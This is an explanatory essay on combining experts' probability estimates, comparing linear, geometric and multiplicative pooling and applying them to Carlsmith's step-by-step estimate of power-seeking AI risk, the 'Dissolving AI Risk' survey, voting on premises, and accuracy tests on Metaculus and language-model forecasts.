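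Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and 50%. A safety test then produces a result that both consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise, so all odds of catastrophe should quadruple. The first expert's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%, and the second's from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%.

| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 25% |
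| Pool first, then update | 63% | 57% |
| Update first, then pool | 55% | 57% |

Geometric pooling passes because its weights add up to 1. Multiplying every member's odds by L multiplies the pooled odds by L^(w₁ + … + wₙ), which equals L. Linear pooling fails because averaging the probabilities and then multiplying the odds by L usually gives a different result from multiplying first and then averaging.

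Dietrich and List warn that if the order matters, someone can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a court that holds a company's board liable if the board's collective credence that its product would cause harm was above a threshold. If the threshold were 60% and the court used the mean, a board made up of the two experts above would be liable under one order of calculation but not the other.

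Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless doubt that this is a serious problem for the mean. In their example, two racegoers learn from a newspaper that a horse won yesterday. One had thought this likely and the other unlikely, so the first now deserves more weight. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that linear pooling gives the same answer whether the group pools before or after updating on the evidence, provided each expert's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence.

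Suppose the test result had an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert at 10% gave the result a probability of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%, and the expert at 50% gave it 50%. Their weights change from 50% each to 34% and 66%. The weighted mean of their updated credences is 63%, the same as if we had pooled first and then updated.

So external Bayesianity is a reason to prefer geometric pooling only if the experts' weights should stay fixed. Fixed weights are reasonable if they reflect general skill at interpreting evidence, because one test result is little evidence of that skill. They are less reasonable if each weight is the probability that the expert has the right theory, because the test result is then evidence about the theories too.

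For a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling isn't the only rule that satisfies external Bayesianity either. The median of an odd-sized panel also satisfies it, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the same person in the middle. Dietrich (2016) proved in *A Theory of Bayesian Groups* that geometric rules with weights adding up to 1 are the only ones that handle all shared evidence correctly, but the theorem assumes more than two possible outcomes. It also assumes that small changes in credences never make the group's probabilities jump, and that the group treats all outcomes as equally likely if every member does.

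### What a zero can mean

In geometric pooling, any member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because the product, and so the group's probability, is then zero whatever the others think. Critics usually treat this as a defect. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) argue in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that it can be an advantage, because a person who rules something out may have good evidence for doing so.

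Baccelli and Stewart consider people who start with the same credences and each learn some fact that rules out certain possibilities. Everyone then reports their updated credences in all the possibilities. They prove that geometric pooling always gives the probabilities that someone who knew all the facts would have, while linear pooling does so only if everyone learned the same thing.

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with a coin tossed twice. One observer sees the first toss land heads, and another sees the second land tails.

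| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both observers at the start | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| First observer afterwards | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Second observer afterwards | 0% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Geometric pool | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The observers' combined information shows that the coin landed heads and then tails. The geometric pool reflects this, but the mean gives two-thirds of its probability to sequences that one of the observers has ruled out.

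Pettigrew and Weisberg think the result offers only limited support for geometric pooling. Other rules share the property, including one that uses harmonic means. If the observers start with different credences, the geometric pool also mixes those starting credences, and someone who is only after the other person's evidence may not want that. Anyone who reports a credence in every possible sequence has effectively revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them directly.

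The advantage mostly disappears when evidence makes possibilities less likely without ruling them out, as nearly all evidence about AI catastrophe does. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people start with the same credences about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, but the geometric pool of their credences is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100, which is the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence. This happens because the geometric pool takes the square root of the product of their credences. The square root of zero is zero, so a possibility that either person has ruled out stays ruled out, but taking the square root weakens evidence that only shifts the odds.

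A very low number in a survey about AI may also reflect overconfidence or careless rounding. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 10% and a tenth says one in a billion. The mean is 9%, but the geometric pool is 1.7%. If the tenth expert writes 0%, the geometric pool is zero. An analyst can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. Using 0.1% gives a pool of 6.5%, while using 0.0001% gives 3.4%.

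### When each expert has separate evidence

Suppose two experts start with a shared credence of 1% in a catastrophe, and each ends up at 10%. Their odds have gone from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, so each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. If they read the same report, the factor of 11 counts once, and 10% is the right answer for the group. If they made separate discoveries, and the two discoveries are independent both when a catastrophe is coming and when it isn't, the factor counts twice:

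odds = (1 / 99) × 11 × 11 = 121 / 99, which is a probability of 55%

The mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds both give 10% in each case, because they preserve unanimity. Dietrich and List argue that a group whose members have separate evidence shouldn't always preserve unanimity.

The rule that gives 55% is multiplicative pooling. For a yes-or-no question with shared starting odds o₀, the formula is:

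pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀^(n − 1)

Dividing by the starting odds prevents the rule from counting the shared starting point once for every member.

Dietrich and List derive the rule from a condition they call individualwise Bayesianity, under which it shouldn't matter whether one member learns something before the group pools its credences or the whole group learns it afterwards. The short proof for a yes-or-no question starts with everyone at even odds and moves the members to their actual odds one at a time. Each move must multiply the group's odds by the same factor as that member's odds, so the group's odds end up as a constant times the product of everyone's odds. If nobody has learned anything, the group should also stay at the shared starting credence, and this requirement fixes the constant. Unlike the theorem for the mean, this one holds even when there are only two outcomes.

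Geometric pooling gives too little weight to private evidence. If one member of a panel of five finds evidence that multiplies their odds by 32, the panel's pooled odds only double, since 2 is the fifth root of 32.

Dietrich (2016) proves that no pooling rule can correctly handle both shared and private evidence that shifts odds in this way. Suppose two people's odds both double. The group's odds should also double if they saw the same evidence, but quadruple if they saw independent evidence. A pooling rule uses only the credences, which are identical in the two cases, so it must give the wrong answer in at least one of them. Averaging credences fails every version of group learning that Dietrich considers.

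The practical difficulty with multiplicative pooling is that its answer depends enormously on where people started:

| Shared starting credence | Two experts at 10% | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 38% | 58% |
| 5% | 19% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

The panel's credences are the same in every row. If everyone started at 1%, the members at 6%, 20% and 60% must have seen strong evidence of danger. If everyone started at 10%, most of the panel must have seen evidence of safety. Surveys about AI rarely ask people what probability they started with, and many respondents couldn't say. They probably didn't all start with the same one.

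Partly shared evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose the two experts at 10% started at 1%, and half of each one's evidence, measured by its effect on the logarithm of the odds, came from a report that both read. The report multiplied each expert's odds by √11, and so did each expert's private evidence. Counting the report once, along with both experts' private evidence, multiplies the original odds by about 36.5, which gives 27%. That is nearly halfway between the answers for fully shared and fully separate evidence, and nobody could calculate it from the experts' credences alone.

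Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits a group whose members have the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplicative pooling suits a group whose members have separate information, apart from some common background. They think linear pooling can represent a group's opinions fairly but isn't a good way to work out what the evidence supports.

Elkin and Pettigrew are more sympathetic to the mean. They report a theorem of Pettigrew's that if a group's probabilities are not a weighted mean of its members' credences, there is some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem rules out only answers above the highest credence or below the lowest, so it permits geometric pooling. It rules out 55% for two experts who are both at 10%, because each would expect 10% to be more accurate. But they would expect this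 only because they haven't heard each other's evidence. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep a joint public statement within the range of its signatories' opinions, but it gives an outsider who is combining what they know little reason to stay within that range.

A typical panel on AI risk falls between Dietrich and List's two cases. Its members share much of their evidence, which favours geometric pooling. But some work at AI companies and have seen unpublished results, which their colleagues may have seen too. Dietrich and List say that neither rule is right for such a group, and that a better one would have to account for which members have which evidence.

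### Why some forecasters push the answer away from 50%

Organisers of forecasting contests usually can't find out what each forecaster knows, so some use a shortcut called extremizing. They pool the forecasts and raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. If two forecasters both say 80%, the pooled odds are 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%.

The reasoning is much the same as for multiplicative pooling. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so they stay closer to the starting probability than someone with all of it would. The right power for the geometric pool would be the number of forecasters if everyone started at 50% and had completely separate evidence, and 1 if everyone had the same evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew mention another reason to correct the mean in particular, which is that it tends to be near 50% when opinions are diverse.

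But 50% is a strange starting point for an AI catastrophe. Applying the same power of 1.5 to two experts who both say 10% lowers the pool to 3.6%. If they started at 1% and have at least some separate evidence, the answer should be above 10%. The correction should push the pool away from the shared starting credence, which in this case gives 27%, the same as when half of each expert's evidence was shared. Someone who extremizes survey results about rare disasters without thinking about the starting point can easily move them in the wrong direction. (Whether extremizing has improved real forecasts is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

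### Rival models and considered opinions

Jaime Sevilla, who works on AI forecasting, has recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord think the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is often better. Much of their disagreement is about what the forecasts represent.

Besides external Bayesianity and past accuracy, Sevilla points to cases where an extreme forecast contains valuable information. Suppose an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%. If the insider said 0.01% instead, the mean would stay at about 5%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. This is a fair criticism of the equally weighted mean, but neither formula uses the fact that the insider is better informed. Someone who knows this could give the insider more weight.

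Ord often thinks of the forecasts as rival models, one of which is right. Suppose there are two equally likely models of how AI development will go. On the first, catastrophe has a probability of 90%, and on the second, 1%. If exactly one of them is right, the overall probability follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1% = 45.5%

Geometric pooling gives 23%, which is wrong. No evidence about the world could justify that figure for someone who still thinks the models are equally likely and that one must be right. Lowering the second model's estimate from 1% to one in a billion should hardly change the answer, because the first model still has an even chance of being right. The mean would be 45%, but the geometric pool would fall below 0.01%.

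Sevilla accepts that the mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions but defends geometric pooling for experts who have already taken everything into account. The right method for a survey of AI researchers therefore depends on which of these cases it resembles.

Suppose two researchers know both models, and one gives the first model an 80% chance of being right while the other gives it 20%. Their credences in catastrophe are then 72.2% and 18.8%. The mean is still 45.5% and the geometric pool is 43.7%, so the choice of rule hardly matters, though it mattered a great deal when the two numbers came directly from the models. If all researchers had weighed each other's models this way, we might expect their answers to be closer together than they are. An extremely wide spread suggests that some are reporting the output of one favoured model, which is a reason to take the mean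 more seriously.

The two-model argument makes strong assumptions, so it doesn't establish that the mean is the right rule for surveys. Both models could be wrong, and they might not be equally likely. In the panel of five, giving each member's number a one-in-five chance of being right guarantees a result of at least 12%, because the member at 60% contributes that much alone. An analyst who thinks that member's model has only a 2% chance of being right should give it a weight of 2%. Using equal weights, even by default, means judging the models equally likely to be right.

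An example from Ord shows that every way of averaging probabilities can give the wrong answer. Three players, A, B and C, each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and both privately say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player with the king would have said 0%. So C must have it, and the right answer is 100%.

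The mean and the geometric pool are both 50%. Multiplicative pooling gives 67%, which is still too low. C's chance of winning at the start was one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and the two players' answers each double the odds, bringing them to 2 to 1. The formula falls short because it treats the answers as independent evidence, and they aren't. If C doesn't have the king, either A or B must have it, so their two answers together prove that C has it. An outsider can work this out only by knowing the rules of the game, and a panel's credences about AI don't come with such rules.

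### How scoring rules lead to different averages

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds is also closely connected to the choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches each proper scoring rule with a pooling rule, using the gap between the score a forecast gets if the event happens and the score it gets if it doesn't.

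For a forecast of p, the gaps are:

- Brier score: (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p
- Logarithmic score: ln(p) − ln(1 − p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Forecasts can be pooled using the gap between the score a forecast would get if the event happened and the score it would get if it didn't. The pooled forecast is the probability whose gap equals the average of the individual gaps. With the Brier score, the gap changes by the same amount for every percentage point, so the pooled forecast is the mean of the probabilities. With the logarithmic score, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds.

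The matching pool is also the safest improvement on choosing an expert at random. Take the experts at 10% and 50% again, whose linear pool is 30% and whose geometric pool is 25%:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, average of the two experts | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier score, forecast of 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log score, average of the two experts | −1.50 | −0.40 |
| Log score, forecast of 25% | −1.39 | −0.29 |

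A forecast of 30% improves the Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the catastrophe happens. This improvement equals the variance from the squared-error identity, and no other forecast guarantees as much. A higher forecast would improve the score more if the catastrophe happened but less if it didn't. For the logarithmic score, a forecast of 25% gives the largest guaranteed improvement, about 0.11.

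*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had previously noticed this match between the two best-known scores and the two best-known pooling rules. Both scores are widely used, but linear pooling is far more common than geometric pooling.

The match makes sense because the two scores treat small probabilities differently. If a catastrophe happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost equally bad, but logarithmic scores of −4.6 and −9.2. People who care about the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 therefore have a reason to prefer both the logarithmic score and a pooling rule that doesn't treat the two risks as nearly the same.

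Even so, someone who prefers the logarithmic score doesn't have to use geometric pooling, because the guarantee concerns only the worst case compared with a random expert. They could instead choose the forecast that the experts, on average, expect to score best. Under any proper scoring rule, that forecast is the mean of the experts' probabilities. Averaging the two experts' expected scores is the same as calculating the expected score with a credence of 30%, and 30% is then the best forecast by the definition of a proper rule. With the logarithmic score, the average expected score is −0.611 for a forecast of 30% and −0.617 for one of 25%.

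## Pooling a risk estimate step by step or as a whole

In the panels discussed so far, each person gave one number for the whole risk. Many published estimates of AI risk are instead products of several probabilities, one for each step on the way to a catastrophe. A group can then pool its members' estimates for each step and multiply the results, or multiply each member's estimates and pool the products. The two orders can give very different results, even with the same people and the same pooling rule.

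Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, produced the standard example. It estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. Each probability supposes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
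| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%, though Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10% in 2022. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one, and that they may avoid very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the total. The product is also a lower bound, because AI could cause this kind of catastrophe even if some of the six steps were false.

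### One person at 10%, another at 99%

An example from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much the order of pooling and multiplying can matter. Aida gives 10% to each of six steps, and Bjorn gives 99% to each. Aida's total is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, while Bjorn's is 0.99⁶, or 94%.

| | Mean | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then pool | 47% | 0.4% |
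| Pool each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 21% |

Averaging the two totals gives 47%, which is half of Bjorn's 94%, because Aida's total adds almost nothing. Pooling the totals geometrically gives 0.4%, because Aida's odds are about 1 to a million, Bjorn's are about 16 to 1, and the geometric mean of these is 0.004. If the group pools each step first, the average for a step is 54.5%, and 0.545⁶ is 2.6%. The geometric mean of the odds for a step, 1 to 9 and 99 to 1, is 3.3 to 1, or 77%, and multiplying six of these gives 21%.

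So pooling step by step lowers the mean but raises the geometric pool. The geometric pool rises because geometric pooling favours the estimate further from even odds, which is Bjorn's on a single step but Aida's, by a long way, on the total.

The mean falls because pooling each step separately ignores who gave which answer. Multiplying the six averages gives the same result as choosing Aida's or Bjorn's answer by coin toss at each step, then averaging the products over all 64 possible sequences. Only two of those sequences, all of Aida's answers and all of Bjorn's, represent a view that either of them holds. Suppose they swapped answers on the last three steps, so that each gave 10% to three steps and 99% to the other three. Both would then put the total risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but pooling step by step would still give 2.6% by the mean and 21% geometrically.

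Pooling step by step also gives 47% if the weights are updated after each step instead of staying fixed. If the first step happens, that is evidence for Bjorn's view, because Bjorn gave it 99% and Aida only 10%. Bjorn's weight should then rise from 50% to 91%, by the same reweighting that Raiffa used for shared evidence. The group's probability for the second step becomes 91% instead of 54.5%, and its probabilities for the remaining four are 98% or 99%. Multiplying the group's probabilities for all six steps gives 47%.

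Whether to pool each step or the totals depends on why a person's answers to different steps tend to go together. If Aida and Bjorn have rival theories and one of them is right, the mean of their totals is the better answer. But suppose there are six steps and the evidence supports 50% for each. Half the group is gloomy by temperament and says 70% every time, while the other half is cheerful and says 30%. Taking the mean at each step cancels these biases and gives the right total, 1.6%. The mean of the totals is 5.9%, because multiplying puts the gloomy half's total much further above 1.6% than the cheerful half's total is below it.

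### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The commenter was responding to "Dissolving AI Risk", an essay that a health economist posted on the forum in 2022. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was offering prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build AI with general human-level abilities, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. The essay argues that we probably live in a world where the risk from AI escaping human control is below 3%.

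The author first searched the forum and a related site, LessWrong, for models that gave a probability to each step, and found Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. The author then surveyed 42 people from these sites and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. For the survey, the author adapted Carlsmith's steps to the prize question by dropping the 2070 deadline, asking people to suppose that someone builds the AI, and separating deliberate misuse from loss of control. The author changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that all odds would be finite.

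The author analysed the answers with a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why nobody has detected alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplies the six answers together. It does this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The mean of all the results was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, which the essay uses as its headline figure.

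In the comments, the author also calculated what happens without mixing people's answers. Together with the figures in the essay, this gives the same comparison as for Aida and Bjorn:

| | Mean | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, then pool | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |

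The essay's main contrast is between 18.7% and 1.6%. The drop comes from applying geometric pooling to totals instead of steps, though the author attributes it to people's poor intuitions about uncertain probabilities. Uncertainty does explain why so many of the simulated results are low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% can't raise that. But uncertainty doesn't lower the mean of the results. When the answers are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, as another reader pointed out, so the 5,000 simulations weren't needed to find the mean.

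The author called the objection about independence "unquestionably the strongest argument" against the method, but found that the 42 people's answers to different steps were not alarmingly correlated, though more so than chance would produce. The table suggests the correlation matters quite a lot, because the mean in the first row is nearly twice the mean in the second. If people's answers to different steps were unrelated, the two means should be close, apart from luck and a few missing answers. The author accepted that mixing might roughly halve the result, but didn't think this ruled out the method when the estimates vary by factors of ten.

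The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show a similar pattern. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every step. The mean of their overall probabilities is 11%, but multiplying together the mean probabilities for each step gives 5.6%.

A few extreme answers also had a large effect. In a random mixture, one person's very low answer to one step can greatly lower products made up mostly of other people's answers. When a reader asked about outliers, the author reran the simulation without the lowest 10% of estimates, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Another reader asked whether the highest estimates had been removed too.

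### Which figure should guide a bet?

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation argued that anyone betting on the essay's results should use their mean, much as Ord argues for rival models. If your chance of winning a game is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose gains $5 on average. The geometric pool, 9%, would make it look like an average loss of $11. (The commenter's figure of 9.85% is the odds before conversion to a probability.)

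The same reasoning applies if the simulated results are possible worlds, as the essay describes them. The essay gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Another reader noted that those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk. So the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

The author agreed that the choice of average was crucial for the prize, but only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought the spread of results mattered more. The author's analogy is a homeowner whose house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by Smith have a 50% chance and all others 1%. The owner would now want to find out who wired the house, then sell it if Smith did or stop worrying if he didn't, instead of buying expensive insurance either way.

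This is a good argument for investigating which world we live in if the worlds are real, but the survey doesn't show that they are. One respondent might say 50% because they think AI safety is either very easy or nearly impossible, and another because they think the outcome depends on a political decision that could go either way. Both give the same answer, but only the first believes in high-risk and low-risk worlds. The spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between people and from combinations of answers that no respondent gave. Someone who treats the 42 respondents as forecasters, rather than treating their answers as descriptions of possible worlds, has more reason to use geometric pooling, but should then apply it to the respondents' actual totals, which gives 2.3%.

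### When the total doesn't match the steps

People can also estimate the total risk directly, and their estimate may not equal the product of their answers to the individual steps. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith discusses the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In May 2023, their median answers to the six steps multiplied to about 0.2%, while their median estimate of the total risk was 1%. In September 2022, when 21 of them answered alone, the product of the step medians was instead the higher figure, at 0.9%, and the median total was 0.3%.

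Part of the gap arises because the median person on one step needn't be the median person on the next. But some individuals' estimates were also inconsistent. One superforecaster's probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.4%, yet the same person put the overall risk at 15%. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether multiplying had given them a different answer from a direct estimate, because critics suspect that multiplying many steps pushes estimates down. Multiplying six numbers picked at random between 10% and 90% gives 1.6% on average, so even people guessing at random would seem to think the risk is low.

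Asking about the steps needed for safety could bias the estimate upward instead. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the steps describe how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety requires six things to go right, and someone gives each an 80% chance, the chance of failure is 74%. If a list of steps biases everyone's estimates in the same direction, pooling can't correct for it.

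### A majority for every step and against the conclusion

Voting has its own version of this problem, called the discursive dilemma. In an example from Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, a city council can get public funding for a new harbour only if there is enough demand and the nearby marine reserve would be safe:

| | Enough demand? | Reserve safe? | Build the harbour? |
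|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | yes | yes | yes |
| Two members | yes | no | no |
| Two members | no | yes | no |
| Result | yes, 5 to 2 | yes, 5 to 2 | no, 4 to 3 |

Every member is consistent, but the council accepts both reasons for building and then votes not to build. With Carlsmith's six steps, the conflict can be much worse. Suppose six experts each reject a different step and accept the other five, and a seventh accepts all six. Each step passes 6 to 1, but the conclusion fails by the same margin because only the seventh expert accepts every step.

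Under premise-based voting, the group votes on each step and accepts whatever follows from the results. Under conclusion-based voting, it votes only on the conclusion. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to compare the two when a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true. They assume that each voter has the same chance of being right about each premise, and that these judgments are independent across voters and premises.

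Suppose the premises are "AI systems will seek power" and "people will fail to stop them", and each voter is right about each premise 60% of the time. If both are true, a voter will accept both, and therefore the conclusion, only 36% of the time. Even a large group will then almost always vote the wrong way on the conclusion, though it will probably get both premises right:

| | 101 voters, each premise 50% likely | 3 voters, each premise 10% likely |
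|---|---|---|
| Premise-based: right overall | 98% | 85% |
| Conclusion-based: right overall | 75% | 91% |
| Premise-based: right when the danger is real | 96% | 42% |
| Conclusion-based: right when the danger is real | 0.2% | 30% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that premise-based voting is usually more reliable, and always more likely to be right for the right reasons. Conclusion-based voting can do better overall with few voters, low competence and unlikely premises, as in the last column, because it produces a "no" more often, and a "no" can be correct even if the voter has misjudged both premises. This is a weak reason to use it for rare dangers, since a group that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time in that column but would never detect the danger.

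In conclusion-based voting on a six-step argument whose steps are all true, most voters can be expected to recognise the danger only if each is right about each step more than 89% of the time. At 89%, a voter's chance of being right about all six is 0.89⁶, or about one half.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, also find an advantage for premise-based voting in finite groups of rational people who all want the right decision. Hartmann and Sprenger show that it is the best of a broad class of rules for judging the whole situation correctly, reasons included. But they point out that splitting a motion into separate votes can be slow, and that members may refuse to accept a conclusion that most of them reject.

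These results depend on independence across steps, which the forum critics doubted. If each voter were either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures would give the same result. Premise-based voting also works badly when the steps are only probable. If everyone gives each of six steps a 70% chance, each step passes unanimously and the group concludes that the catastrophe will happen, although every member puts its probability at 12%. Rabinowicz and Bovens consider a version that accounts for the size of each majority, but it wouldn't help here because every vote is unanimous despite the members' doubts.

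### Premise-based pooling

Pooling probabilities for the premises keeps those doubts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study rules under which the group's probability for each premise depends only on the members' credences in that premise. The group's probabilities for combinations of premises can depend on other things as well. The theorem for the mean assumes eventwise independence, a stronger condition that applies the same restriction to combinations.

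They also consider requiring the group to be certain of anything, including a combination of premises, that all its members are certain of. If there are at least three premises and they don't form a simple chain in which each implies the next, the only possible rule for the premises is then a weighted or unweighted mean that uses the same weights for every premise. In yes-or-no voting, similar conditions lead to a dictatorship. Majority voting on premises avoids dictatorship only by violating the certainty requirement. If the seventh expert left the panel above, each of the six steps would still pass, 5 to 1, and the group would accept a conclusion that every member rejects.

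Multiplying the pooled estimates for each step also breaks the requirement. Suppose six people estimate six steps, and each gives 0% to a different step and 100% to the others. Everyone's total is 0%, but the mean for each step is 83%, and multiplying the six means gives 33%.

The condition on weights is awkward for expert panels, because one attraction of going step by step is that an economist can have more say about incentives and an engineer about safety. But suppose both are certain that two steps will either happen together or not at all, and they disagree about which. Giving the experts different weights on the two steps would then produce different probabilities for the steps, even though both experts think the probabilities must be equal. A panel can still vary the weights, but it has to accept that the pooled estimate may contradict something all its members are certain of.

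Dietrich and List suggest that the group combine its probabilities for the premises with an estimate of how the premises are correlated, rather than just multiplying them. That estimate could come from the members' own opinions, but in Aida and Bjorn's case it could be misleading. If both think the six steps are independent, their pooled estimate of the correlation is zero, and the probability of all six steps comes out at 2.6%. But someone who thinks one of them has the right theory, and doesn't know which, should expect the steps to be strongly correlated, because each step that happens is evidence for Bjorn's theory. Neither Aida nor Bjorn would report this correlation, because it comes from not knowing whom to believe.

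A survey that publishes only the average for each step barely constrains the overall risk estimate. If six events each have a 54.5% chance, the probability that all six happen can be anywhere from 0% to 54.5%. Readers need each respondent's full set of answers to narrow that range.

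## Which rules have been more accurate where answers are known

The right pooling rule depends on what a panel's members know and how much of that knowledge they share, which organisers can seldom find out. But organisers can apply each rule to past forecasts whose outcomes are now known and see which would have scored best.

The best-known comparison, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), used predictions by over 1,300 people about 69 events in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The paper's own rule, which extremizes by a power estimated from the data, got the best Brier score of the rules compared. The plain geometric mean of odds did worse, but it consistently beat both the mean and the median.

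The mean probably did badly because, as the review article *Forecasting* (2020) explains, it becomes more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse.

In 1978 David Seaver gave 100 general-knowledge questions to 11 groups of four people, and the mean of their probabilities did about as well as the geometric mean of their odds. The individual answers were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results.

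### Metaculus questions and crowds of AI models

Simon M, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran a larger comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table shows Brier scores and log penalties (logarithmic scores without the minus sign), and lower is better for both. The "recent" columns show results with newer forecasts weighted more heavily.

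| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent | Log penalty, equal weights | Log penalty, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| The same, odds raised to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

Geometric pooling again beat the mean and the median. Switching from the mean to geometric pooling improved the Brier score by 0.008, less than the 0.016 gained by keeping the mean and giving recent forecasts more weight.

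Extremizing did little to improve the Brier score and clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Simon M attributes this to Metaculus forecasters having been underconfident and then improving. If so, extremizing helps while a particular crowd is underconfident and does harm once it no longer is.

A stranger result supports the same conclusion. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities scored slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, although it gives inconsistent answers for an event and its opposite. It lowers every estimate a little, and Metaculus users had been overestimating how often the answer would be yes. When Jaime Sevilla later repeated the test on newer data, the advantage disappeared.

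The mean has also been more accurate than the median and the geometric pool. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 94 questions from the prediction site Manifold. All the questions were settled after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the internet. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the geometric pool did worse than either. The order was the same for the ten large commercial models (0.312, 0.343 and 0.360) and the five small ones (0.340, 0.354 and 0.378) separately.

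These scores are terrible, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The models' mean was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions, so their forecasts contained almost no information about the answers, yet they were often far from 50%. With forecasts like these, a rule does best by staying near 50%, and the mean stays nearer than the geometric pool. The result is a good reason not to use geometric pooling for confident people who know very little, but it is weaker evidence about a well-informed panel. Other AI systems are much better forecasters, and Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best of them about level with the superforecasters' median.

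Douven also trained a simple statistical model on 160 earlier questions to find the best weights, and it scored 0.241. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a yes from any of those nine moved the combined forecast towards no. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors were unlike those of the other models, and hardly depended on each model's accuracy.

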